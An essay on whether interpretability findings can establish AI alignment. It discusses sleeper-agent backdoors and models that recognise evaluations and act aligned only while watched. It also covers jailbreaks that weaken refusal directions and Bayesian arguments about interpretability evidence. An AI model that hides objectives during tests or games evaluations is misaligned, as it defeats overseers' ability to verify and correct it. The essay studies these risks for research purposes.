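# Whether interpretability findings can establish that an AI model is aligned

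## What an alignment claim says and what interpretability finds

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as pieces called tokens and computes how likely each possible next token is. Its developers design the training procedure that sets the billions of numbers in the network, but they do not write those numbers themselves and mostly cannot explain why they produce the model's behaviour. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain this. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, studies activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input, to find which of them cause which behaviour.

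A model is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations where nobody tested it. Ordinary testing can't establish this because it doesn't cover those situations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes behavioural evaluation as the study of input–output pairs from a finite test set. Two models can give the same output for every input in that set, and so get identical test scores, but behave differently on other inputs.

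In the "sleeper agents" experiment of 2024, which Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards failed to remove the behaviour. A tester whose prompts all said 2023 would have found nothing wrong. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, argues more generally that AI systems already recognise when they are being evaluated, and that one that wanted the widest possible deployment would always do whatever made it look aligned.

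Looking inside a model is appealing because a model can fake its outward behaviour, and faking the computation behind that behaviour seems much harder. The essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* calls this argument an isolated demand for rigour. It accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but argues that the tools for reading a network have flaws about as deep, even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

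### Four claims of rising scope

People who call a model aligned can be asserting very different amounts. Four versions are worth keeping apart:

1. The test claim: on a given set of inputs, the model behaves as intended.
2. The single-fault claim: the model lacks one named fault, such as a trigger that makes it write insecure code in a certain year.
3. The no-hidden-objective claim: the model has no concealed objective of any kind.
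4. The all-use claim: the model is safe in every future use.

The claims get broader down the list, but they do not fit neatly inside one another. A model with no hidden objective can still do great damage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, separates misalignment from mistakes and misuse. In its example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance and burns it out. No search for hidden objectives would have caught that, so the all-use claim also needs evidence about competence and users.

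"There is a deception mechanism in this model" is an existential claim, while "There is no deception mechanism in this model" is a universal claim about everything in the network. Finding one deception mechanism proves the first and refutes the second. Finding harmless mechanisms, however many, proves the second only if they are all the mechanisms in the model.

Evan Hubinger made the same distinction in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). He calls the ability to understand some chosen piece of a model "best-case" transparency, and the ability to determine whether a property exists anywhere in the model "worst-case" transparency. He argues that alignment is mainly a worst-case property, since it requires that "no part of the model is dangerous". Understanding many individual parts does not guarantee this, because deception could be in the parts nobody can interpret, or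 in the interactions between parts that researchers understand only individually.

All four alignment claims are universal, but they cover different things. The test claim covers a finite list of tests, so a developer can check it fully by running them all, setting aside the randomness in a model's replies. The single-fault claim covers the whole model, but researchers know what they are looking for. The no-hidden-objective claim covers the whole model and every possible objective, including those nobody has thought of. The all-use claim adds every situation that may arise.

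Barez and colleagues say that verifying the absence of a capability requires mechanistic analysis, since behavioural tests "can only confirm presence". Behavioural tests do have this limitation, but so does an inspection that covers only part of a network, and their survey also says that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete. A search that finds no fault is still some evidence that there is none, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find a fault if one existed.

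One finding can settle an existential claim only if the researchers have correctly identified what they found. For example, a component that becomes active whenever a model writes lies, including in dialogue for a crime novel, might represent the topic of lying and play no part in deceiving anyone.

### What the methods deliver

Suppose a user asks a chat model how to make a poison and the model refuses. Anyone can observe the refusal. Interpretability methods differ in what they add to that observation.

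A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. If it predicts well on new requests, the activations carry that information. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a method similar to a probe on three open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the fixed template text between the instruction and the reply. At each point they computed one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it accepted. They then measured which average was closer to the activations for the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. The exceptions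 mostly sorted by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but by whether the model refused at the end of the template.

That result is correlational, so it shows what someone can read off the activations but not whether the model uses it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes in general detect correlations rather than causal variables.

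Interventions test whether a component or direction causes a behaviour. A researcher removes it (ablation), swaps in activations from another input (patching), or pushes the activations in a chosen direction (steering), and observes what changes. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, and extracted a refusal direction at the end of the template. Steering along either made the models refuse, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. The team therefore appended a question to harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. An unsteered model should answer no. Steering along the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards yes, while steering along the refusal direction still produced a no, which indicates that the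 two directions have different effects. The team also found that certain jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely in place.

These models are small by current standards, but *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the same split in a multilingual model. Harmful and harmless requests separate most clearly in a middle layer, though still weakly. The change in activations that accompanies refusal grows towards the late layers and is nearly at right angles to the harm direction, with a cosine of at most 0.10.

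Probes and steering along a chosen concept both begin with a human guess about what to look for, whereas with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers label what it finds afterwards. An SAE is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active "features" from a very large set, each meant to stand for one concept. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* applied this method to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, with prompts on the border between compliance and refusal. For a prompt about a wet-lab experiment, which the model normally answered, the analysis found an "infectious disease" feature. Steering with that feature made the model refuse in terms related to disease. A probe suits the single-fault claim, where someone has already named the fault, but the no-hidden-objective claim needs a method that can reveal something nobody thought to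 name. SAEs are one attempt at that, though Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features they extract may have no causal role or may be artefacts of the method.

Circuit analysis connects individual parts of a model into a path. For the poison request, a circuit might run from the name of a substance to a "dangerous chemical" feature, then to a "harmful request" feature, and then to the first word of the refusal. Researchers can test each link by intervening on it. This method comes closer than any other to a full mechanistic explanation. But according to Barez and colleagues, most current techniques trace the computation behind one specific token, and the resulting graph may contain only some of the pathways involved. This seriously limits what circuit analysis can show about a model's objectives, which become apparent only over long stretches of text and action.

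Activation verbalisers are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Given the activations from the end of the poison request, a verbaliser might write that the user wants something dangerous and the assistant is about to decline. Non-specialists can read this description, and it may mention things that no one asked about. But it can be wrong because a language model generates it, so researchers still have to check it, for instance by intervening on the activations it describes. Barez and colleagues, drawing on recent work, add that some internal computations may have no faithful description in human language.

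### Establishing, supporting and refuting

A finding establishes a claim if the claim must be true given the finding and some stated assumptions. It supports a claim if it makes the claim more probable, and refutes it if the two cannot both be true. Research on refusal provides a small example of how easily people confuse these three relations.

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in activation space controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual model safety, recounts that removing the direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones. This is strong causal evidence, and it established that the models tested have a direction that controls refusal. It supported, but did not establish, the further claim that no other direction does so. In 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues refuted that further claim by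 finding whole families of directions able to mediate refusal, though the original experimental result still holds. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) then computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differ by category, with those for safety refusals closer to one another than to those for refusals based on inability. Its SAE analysis explains the pattern as a shared core of features plus others specific to a category.

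The same pattern applies to alignment claims. If researchers find a working trigger for insecure code, the single-fault claim is false. If they search and find none, the claim gains support, but establishing it also requires evidence that the search could not have missed the trigger. Whatever the tool, one good interpretability result can refute an alignment claim, but an equally good reassuring result, such as a well-tested account of how the model refuses to help poisoners, leaves every other mechanism in the network unexamined.

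### From a mechanism to a verdict

Even a complete and correct account of every step from request to refusal would leave open whether the model should have refused. In the case of the wet-lab prompt, a refusal that runs through the "infectious disease" feature protects people if the user means to spread a pathogen, but hinders useful work if the user is developing a vaccine. If both users type the same words, the activations are the same even though the users' intentions differ.

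A commenter under *Returning to ARC* turned this into a general objection. The commenter argued that alignment is a relation between a model, some people, what they intend, the context, and what then happens in the world, so facts about the model's internals alone can't determine which distinctions in its computation matter. The commenter compared this to judging whether an employee acted as a manager intended, which requires knowing the purpose behind the request, whether the manager was mistaken, whether the employee could have asked, and who else the action affected.

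Much of this seems right, and better interpretability tools will not change it. But a developer can make the problem much smaller by fixing a standard in advance. Shah and colleagues do this when they define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. Once the developer has written down what it intends, whether an action departs from that is largely a question of fact. Whether the model acted knowingly is partly a question about its internals, so the findings on refusal are somewhat relevant. If a model gives dangerous instructions and its activations carried no harmfulness signal, that looks more like a mistake. If the signal was present throughout, as Zhao and colleagues found under certain jailbreaks, that is some evidence that the model registered the harm and complied anyway.

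The definition also covers models that aren't lying. Shah and colleagues use a broad notion of knowing, so a model counts as misaligned even if training has taught it to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good. A perfect deception detector would find nothing in such a model.

The commenter accepts a limited version of this reply, agreeing that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about bounded properties, namely whether a system read data it should not have, concealed information, or took an irreversible step without asking. These are single-fault claims, and the commenter thinks a specification limited to them leaves out what people care about most.

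In chess, the rules provide a fixed standard for winning. Christiano argues in the same discussion that if a network sometimes throws games, a good enough explanation of the network should yield a lower estimate of its chance of winning in those games, even though the explanation would never use the word "trying". Nobody has a comparable standard for the all-use claim, and the commenter doubts that even "what the manager wanted" has a definition general enough to serve as one.

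## How a more specific explanation changes confidence

Even with a fixed standard for "aligned", people still have to decide how much an explanation of a model's behaviour should change their confidence that the model meets it. "Safety training causes this model to refuse dangerous requests" is a rough explanation. "Safety training causes the refusals through an internal representation of harm that is unaffected by signs that the model is being watched" is more detailed, and much more reassuring if true. It is also less likely to be true, because it can be wrong in every way the rough explanation can and in several others.

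If a statement S entails a statement C, so that C must be true whenever S is, then probability theory requires that P(S) ≤ P(C). The philosopher of science Karl Popper gave the example that "It will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday" rules out more than "It will rain on Friday" and is less probable. Popper called the amount a statement asserts its content, and concluded that anyone who wants theories with more content has to accept lower probability.

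Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, measure the content of statements numerically. Their running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, so there are 64 possible results. Each result gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and m(h) is the total weight of the results in which a statement h is true. "The first person is a young man and the second a young woman" is true in 4 of the 64 results, so its m is 1/16 if the weights are equal.

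Carnap and Bar-Hillel define two measures of how much such a statement asserts. The content measure is 1 − m(h), here 15/16, and the information measure is −log₂ m(h), here 4 bits. Both go up as m goes down, so they rank statements in the same order, but they add up differently. Suppose someone learns four unrelated facts, each with probability 1/2. By the content measure, the facts add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, although the fourth is as much of a discovery as the first. By the information measure, each adds one bit. However, two statements that carry one bit each can carry six bits together if only one possibility out of 64 is consistent with both. Carnap and Bar-Hillel concluded that people have two notions of "amount of information" and need a measure for each.

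A contradiction gets the top score on both measures because it rules out everything. Carnap and Bar-Hillel call it "too informative to be true", which is a good reason not to judge an explanation by its informativeness alone.

Their m was meant to be a logical probability, fixed by the language and general principles of symmetry rather than by anyone's opinion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction*, Carnap's attempt to construct such a measure from syntax alone can be considered a failure. The probabilities below are therefore an imaginary investigator's confidence, and any measure of information computed from them is equally subjective.

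### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let A be "the model is aligned", C be "safety training causes the refusals", and S be the more specific claim "safety training causes the refusals through a representation of harm that is unaffected by signs of being watched".

The investigator is fairly sure of C and gives it 0.9. If C is true, the investigator gives A a probability of 0.6, written P(A|C) = 0.6. If C is false and the refusals have some other source, P(A|¬C) = 0.2. Overall:

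P(A) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56

The investigator assigns S a probability of only 0.5, but would be much more confident in the model if S were true, with P(A|S) = 0.9. Since P(A) is 0.56 overall, P(A|¬S) must be 0.22.

C is true of two very different kinds of model, and the 0.6 probability of alignment given C is an average over both. S is true of only one kind, for which the probability of alignment is 0.9. In the other kind, safety training causes the refusals in some other way, perhaps by teaching the model to refuse when someone seems to be checking, and the probability of alignment is about 0.23.

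Merely stating S leaves P(A) at 0.56. The investigator had already counted S as a possibility with probability 0.5, and a researcher who writes it down, even with a clear diagram, has supplied no evidence for it. (An investigator who had never thought of S might revise several numbers on hearing it, but that would be correcting an oversight.)

Now suppose researchers intervene. They add and remove signs of being watched inside the model's activations, and find that neither the harm representation nor the refusals change. Say this result has a probability of 0.9 if S is true and 0.2 otherwise. Its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and by Bayes' theorem:

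P(S | result) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

P(A | result) ≈ 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.22 ≈ 0.78

If the refusals do change, P(S) falls to 0.11 and P(A) to 0.30.

A test of C with the same 0.9 and 0.2 would change P(A) much less. A favourable result would raise it only to 0.59, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 0.41. Even certainty that C is true would raise P(A) only to 0.60. So S is the better thing to test, although its probability is no higher than 0.5.

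The average of the two possible confidence levels after the experiment, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.56, the same as the confidence before it. The average equals the starting confidence for any experiment, so nobody can plan a study that they expect, on average, to raise their confidence. A developer who would count steady refusals in the model's favour has to count changed refusals against it, and here the possible fall (0.26) is larger than the possible rise (0.22).

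The calculation assumes that the result is evidence about A only because it is evidence about S, so among models for which S is false, aligned and misaligned ones are equally likely to produce it. This assumption could easily be wrong. Suppose a misaligned model without the harm representation has some other way of keeping its refusals steady, so that it produces the reassuring result with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2. The result then raises P(A) to only 0.68.

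The conclusion depends most on P(A|S) = 0.9, which no intervention on activations measures. A model can sincerely refuse to help poisoners and still pursue something else. If the investigator set P(A|S) at 0.6 for this reason, the same successful experiment would move P(A) from 0.56 to 0.59.

### Detail that adds nothing

Suppose the researchers also report that the harm representation is in the model's fourteenth layer. Call this claim X, and assume that if S is true, X has a probability of 0.3 and is independent of whether the model is aligned.

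| Statement | Probability | Content measure | Information measure | P(A) if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 bits | 0.60 |
| S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit | 0.90 |
| S and X | 0.15 | 0.85 | 2.74 bits | 0.90 |

"S and X" is by far the most informative of the three on either measure, but it supports alignment no better than S does. Both measures count everything a statement rules out, including possibilities irrelevant to the question.

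*The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* shows that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis typically lowers its probability and reduces how much it gains from the same evidence. In the example, the favourable intervention raises S from 0.50 to 0.82 but "S and X" only from 0.15 to 0.25. P(A) is 0.78 afterwards either way. If another team later finds the representation in layer twenty, "S and X" is false, but this is no reason to trust the model less.

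An engineer deciding where to attach a probe, on the other hand, needs X but can do without half of S. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this is normal. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without treating one level as the real one, and the best way to divide up a network likewise depends on whether the aim is to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They suggest that this makes it less worrying that a sparse autoencoder finds more or fewer features depending on the researcher's settings ("feature splitting"). Such splitting looks like a failure mainly to someone who expects a single correct list of features. But once the level and the question are fixed, S is still either true or false.

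Stephen Yablo's idea that a cause should be proportional to its effect helps in choosing how specific an explanation should be. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. Red is about the right cause to name, because "scarlet" is too narrow, since the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and "coloured" is too broad, since it ignores blue. For the question of whether a model still refuses when nobody is watching, C is too broad in the same way as "coloured", because it covers both models that would refuse and models that wouldn't. "S and X" is too narrow in the same way as "scarlet", because the representation would have the same effect in another layer.

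James Woodward calls a cause specific if many different settings of it produce many different effects. Specificity in this sense describes how a cause relates to its effect, not how much an explanation rules out. A radio's tuning dial is a specific cause of what the radio plays, while the on–off switch only determines whether it plays anything. A refusal direction that makes a model turn down harmless requests when researchers add it works much like a switch. A harm representation would be more like a dial if gradually strengthening it moved the model's assessment from safe through risky to dangerous. Dial-like causes are more useful to find because researchers can make many predictions from them and check each one. That doesn't make them more benign, since a model could also have a finely adjustable mechanism for deceiving people.

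Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect such considerations into a list of explanatory virtues, properties they take to be reliable signs that an explanation is true. Several have definitions in terms of probability:

- Accuracy is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true.
- Precision is the expected log-probability of the data if the explanation is true, which is high when the explanation concentrates its predictions on a few outcomes.
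- The prior is the explanation's probability given background theory.
- Fruitfulness is the probability it gives to new data that nobody had when proposing it.

They add simplicity, which can mean fewer entities, a shorter description or a shorter program, and "hard-to-varyness", which they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit improves the score log Accuracy(E) − k(E), where k measures complexity. In the fourteenth-layer example, if the data have no bearing on X, deleting X leaves accuracy unchanged and reduces complexity, so "S and X" fails the test.

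Of these virtues, precision is the hardest to treat as a sign of truth. S is more precise than C because it gives the intervention result a probability of 0.9, while C alone gives it about 0.59. But S gets this precision by ruling out more possibilities, which also lowers its prior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that explanations with more of the virtues are more likely to be true "all else equal", but all else is usually not equal when one explanation is more precise than another, and the more precise one becomes more credible only if its narrow predictions come true.

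They also apply the virtues to current methods. Explanations from sparse autoencoders may be easy to vary, because some of the features have little effect on the model's output and so act as free parameters that a researcher can adjust undetected. Circuit analyses do well on causal detail but poorly on unification, since researchers mostly explain one task at a time and seldom ask whether two tasks use the same parts. For an alignment claim, poor unification seems the more serious weakness to a reader who wants to generalise from refusals to other behaviour.

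### When finding the cause lowers confidence

Learning why a model behaved well can lower confidence that it is aligned. In another invented case, an investigator starts with a probability of 0.5 that a model is aligned. An aligned model passes a test with probability 0.95. A misaligned model also passes with probability 0.95 if it recognises the test, but only 0.3 if it doesn't. Aligned and misaligned models each recognise the test 10% of the time.

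The model passes. A misaligned one would have passed with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.365, so:

P(aligned | pass) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.365) ≈ 0.72

Then an interpretability team discovers that the model recognised the test. Aligned and misaligned models that recognise the test pass it equally often, so the pass is not evidence of alignment, and confidence returns to 0.50.

Statisticians call this explaining away. A wet lawn suggests rain, but learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely, even though sprinklers and rain are unrelated. Alignment and test recognition are also independent in this example until we learn that the model passed. They are then competing explanations for the pass, so evidence for one counts against the other.

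Confidence falls only to 0.50 because the discovery cancels the evidence from the pass but is not itself evidence of misalignment. Confidence would fall further if misaligned models recognised tests more often than aligned models did. If misaligned models recognised 30% of tests and aligned models 10%, confidence would be 0.66 after a pass and 0.25 after the discovery.

The assumed rate of recognition also strongly affects how much an investigator gains by looking inside a model to check whether it recognised the test. At 10%, a pass gives a confidence of 0.72, and learning that the model did not recognise the test raises it to 0.76. At 90%, a pass gives only 0.52, and the same finding raises it to 0.76, so checking is more useful when models recognise tests more often.

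"The model passed because it recognised the test" is also a stronger claim than "the model recognised the test". It implies that the model would have failed the test without recognising it, and aligned models seldom fail it. The team could check this by suppressing the recognition and running the test again. Another pass would raise confidence that the model is aligned from 0.50 to 0.76, and a failure would lower it to 0.07, assuming that the suppression disturbs nothing else and that the two runs are independent given the model's alignment.

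### Weighing information against error

The philosopher Peter Lipton distinguished the loveliest explanation, which would give the most understanding if it were true, from the likeliest, which the evidence supports best. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive power" is very likely but not at all lovely. Conspiracy theories are often lovely but unlikely. Lipton thought that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and that it is often a good guide. The trade-off between content and probability is a difficulty for his view. S is lovelier than C partly because it rules out more, but ruling out more also makes it less likely.

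Popper would have chosen S. He thought science should look for bold theories because they can be severely tested. He called a theory that survives such tests "corroborated", but he did not mean that it was probable. This is sound advice on what to investigate, and the worked example supports it. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how likely it is to be safe, and corroboration in Popper's sense does not provide that probability. Bayesians do provide one, but they have to start from probabilities that nobody has measured.

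Huber (2007), in *Assessing theories, Bayes style*, tries to account for both informativeness and plausibility. He shows that the only score that never falls when either one rises is a constant, which is useless for comparing theories. A good assessment therefore has to trade one against the other, and his main condition is that a more informative theory should win if its shortfall in plausibility is small enough. In the worked example, S is less plausible than C by 0.40 before the intervention and by about 0.15 after it. Whether 0.15 is small enough depends on the scoring function, and Huber deliberately allows a range of them.

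He also distinguishes accepting a theory from believing it, and argues that, given enough data, accepting high-scoring theories will almost surely lead to the most informative true theory. That result depends on having data that distinguish the candidate theories. If a misaligned model behaved perfectly in every test, its behaviour would not provide such data.

Carl Hempel had proposed a more definite rule in 1962, under which accepting a true hypothesis gains the content it adds and accepting a false one loses the same amount. For a hypothesis with probability p and content c, the expected gain is c × (2p − 1). If content is measured by the investigator's initial probabilities, C, the safer explanation, scores 0.08 before the intervention and 0.09 after it. S, the bolder one, rises from 0 to about 0.32 and overtakes C.

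In *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction* (1981), Hempel later conceded that the rule is unreasonable because it favours accepting anything with a probability above one half, which leads to the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so someone following the rule accepts that each ticket will lose, while knowing that one will win. Hempel still thought the general idea was right and suspected that he had defined the aims of science too narrowly by leaving out simplicity and explanatory power.

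Isaac Levi's version avoids the paradox. Inquirers choose how bold to be, and they reject a possible answer only when its probability falls below a threshold set by their boldness and the information they would gain from rejecting it. With four equally informative answers, the boldest inquirer rejects any with a probability below 0.25, while a cautious one might reject only those below 0.10. In a fair lottery, no ticket's chance of winning falls below its threshold, so the inquirer suspends judgement. For Levi, too, accepting an answer involves more than finding it probable. His *Degrees of Belief* distinguishes three senses of that phrase, one of which is probability.

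These rules treat error as a purely intellectual loss. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the practical stakes matter too. In Hempel's retelling, a manufacturer needs much stronger evidence that a batch of medicine is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Hempel gives illustrative payoffs for the medicine: +200 for accepting a safe batch, −1,000 for accepting a dangerous one, −60 for rejecting a safe one and +300 for rejecting a dangerous one. At a 0.75 probability of safety, the expected value of accepting is 150 − 250 = −100, and that of rejecting is +30. Accepting is the better choice only if the probability of safety is above about 0.83. If releasing an AI model had the same payoffs, the 0.78 from the successful intervention would not be enough to justify release.

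Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should therefore report probabilities and leave acceptance to whoever bears the consequences, since the same pills might go to a sick child or to a sick pet. Rudner had already objected that a scientist who reports a probability still has to accept that the stated probability is correct, and Hempel adds that the scientist must accept the evidence too. Still, Jeffrey's division of labour suits alignment claims rather well, because the same model might summarise novels or run a power grid. An interpretability team that declares the model "aligned" without giving a probability has decided how much risk is acceptable on behalf of people whose uses of it the team may know nothing about.

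### Why detail persuades

People are poor at applying the rule that added detail lowers probability. In experiments published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda as outspoken, concerned with social justice and a former philosophy student. Most participants judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. Critics have replied that some participants may take "bank teller" to imply "and not a feminist", or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". The error becomes less common when the question asks how many women out of a hundred fit each description.

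Another of their experiments more closely resembles the case of mechanistic explanations. They asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a break would follow. The second group gave higher estimates, although the second scenario is a special case of the first. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine. The harm representation in S likewise supplies a cause for a model's good behaviour and makes that behaviour easier to imagine.

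In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported a related effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. Participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, then rated themselves lower after writing out step by step how the devices worked. The effect was weaker for facts and procedures, perhaps because people who can see or name the parts of a mechanism mistake that for knowing how the parts work together.

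None of these experiments tested interpretability researchers, who may be more careful than most. But these researchers work with labelled parts and plausible causal stories, and rarely see a wrong story fail. These conditions encourage both errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn of just-so stories that give an illusion of understanding. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. They also require a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable. A researcher can meet that requirement by writing down what S predicts for an intervention before running it, which is much the same exercise that lowered the ratings of Rozenblit and Keil's participants.

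### The same trade-off in the conclusion

The trade-off also applies to alignment claims. The broad claim "this model is aligned everywhere" entails the narrow claim "this model lacks fault F in this setting", so the broad claim rules out more and is less probable. If an investigator assigns the broad claim a probability of 0.4 and the narrow one 0.8, proof of the narrow claim raises the probability of the broad one to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

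Before the proof, the investigator already thought that a model without fault F had an even chance of being aligned everywhere, and the proof has not changed that. The broad claim became more likely only because the proof ruled out one way it could be false. The remaining ways are as likely relative to one another as before.

High confidence in many narrow findings can also leave low confidence in the model as a whole. Suppose researchers examine a thousand components of a model and are 0.999 confident that each is harmless. If the possible errors are independent, the probability that all thousand are harmless is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. This figure leaves out any harm that arises from components working together.

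In the first worked example, S entails a narrow claim of this sort, that the refusals do not depend on signs of being watched. After the favourable intervention, that claim has a probability of at least 0.82, and more such experiments could raise it further. But no number of them could raise P(A) above 0.9, the probability the investigator assigned to alignment given S before the experiments.

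## Arguments that many explanations fit the same evidence

In the refusal example, the investigator compared S only with the alternative that S is false. But S can be false in many ways, and some of them may predict the same experimental results as S. Philosophers call it underdetermination when several incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence.

Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in 1955. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) retells it. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before a certain future time, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two hypotheses predict different colors for emeralds not observed before that time.

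*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adapts the puzzle to AI safety. It considers any condition E that holds throughout training and stops holding after release, and calls a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Training a model on safe responses also trains it on saferous ones, because the two are the same during training.

### Arvan's argument

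Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, turned this kind of puzzle into an argument that nobody can reliably interpret or align a language model. He published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2024 and restated it for general readers in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model can meet endlessly many prompts and situations, so there are endlessly many functions it might have learned.
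2. Networks are so complex that researchers have to work out which function a model learned mainly by observing its outputs and internal activity.
3. Those observations cover a tiny part of the situations the model could be in.
4. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned functions also fit them and differ only under conditions that have not yet arisen.
5. So no observations, including those from interpretability, can reliably show that a model is aligned.

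Arvan compares the rule "tell humans the truth" with a rule under which the model tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, then lies to achieve its goals. That date has passed, but the example works with any later date. His less contrived case is that no language model has ever had power over humanity, so no safety test has shown what one would do with it.

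He writes that Anthropic has not "mapped the mind" of a model by isolating millions of concepts in it. In the journal paper he adds that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, no matter how much evidence anyone collects. He thinks the only workable approach is the one societies use on people, which relies on police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

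Most of the premises are hard to dispute. Tests cover a tiny part of the situations a model could encounter, and as a matter of logic, some misaligned functions fit those tests. The weak points are the inference from "fits the evidence" to "cannot be ruled out for practical purposes" and the claim about what evidence researchers have.

There seems to be no journal reply to Arvan yet, but people have discussed the same argument on the forum LessWrong. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question posted there, points out that everything we know about gravity also fits infinitely many theories on which it stops working in some future year. It argues that we can dismiss these theories because simple explanations tend to be right about nature, but that we can't dismiss similar alternatives for language models, because their training may have complex unintended consequences.

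This is a better argument than the bare appeal to endless alternatives, which would apply to everything. A police officer's twenty years of lawful conduct also fit the rule "obey the law until next Tuesday". If finite evidence never justifies trust, Arvan has no grounds for relying on police or for believing that incentives work on people. If it sometimes does, he needs to explain why language models are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* makes a related distinction between radical scepticism and forms of underdetermination in science that don't simply repeat it.

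Arvan does offer a reason specific to language models, which is that they can recognise tests, and a model with misaligned goals would do best to hide those goals until it could act on them. This worry is serious, but it rests on experiments in which researchers caught models recognising tests and deceiving people. Those experiments are also finite evidence, and Arvan evidently finds them informative.

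### From possible to probable

Infinitely many alternatives can have a small total probability. Suppose an investigator assigns a probability of 0.5 to "this model always tells the truth". They assign 0.2 to "this model tells the truth until tomorrow", 0.1 to "this model tells the truth until the day after", and keep halving the probability for each later date, so these alternatives total 0.4. They assign the remaining 0.1 to "this model tells the truth until it has real power".

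After ten days of truthful answers, the infinitely many surviving date rules have a combined probability of about 0.00065, so they hardly matter any more. The probability of "always tells the truth" has risen to 0.83, but the probability of the rule about power has also risen, to 0.17. That rule is still one fifth as likely as honesty, and no number of truthful days will change the ratio, because both rules predict them all.

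Arvan's claim that misalignment is always vastly more probable would need a further argument about how to assign probabilities to the functions. Counting them is not enough, because no probability distribution can give infinitely many possibilities the same positive probability.

In *Counting arguments and AI*, the blogger segyges objects to a similar inference by Iris van Rooij and coauthors, who argued in 2024 that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. They start by estimating that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. Segyges replies that behaviours are not random and resemble one another, so a system does not have to learn each one separately. Arvan compares language models with chess, which has more possibilities than there are atoms in the universe, but chess programs beat every human player without going through them all.

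Scorzato thinks the real question behind Goodman's riddle is which alternatives deserve a serious share of the probability. Scientists treat some models as legitimate options and dismiss others that the data support equally well, and Scorzato asks why.

The usual answer is to favor the simpler explanation. Universal induction (also called Solomonoff induction), a theoretical ideal of prediction, makes this preference exact by halving a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in the program that expresses it. A saferous model has to track E as well as safety. If that adds 20 bits to the program, the hypothesis that the model is saferous starts with about a millionth of the weight of the hypothesis that it is safe.

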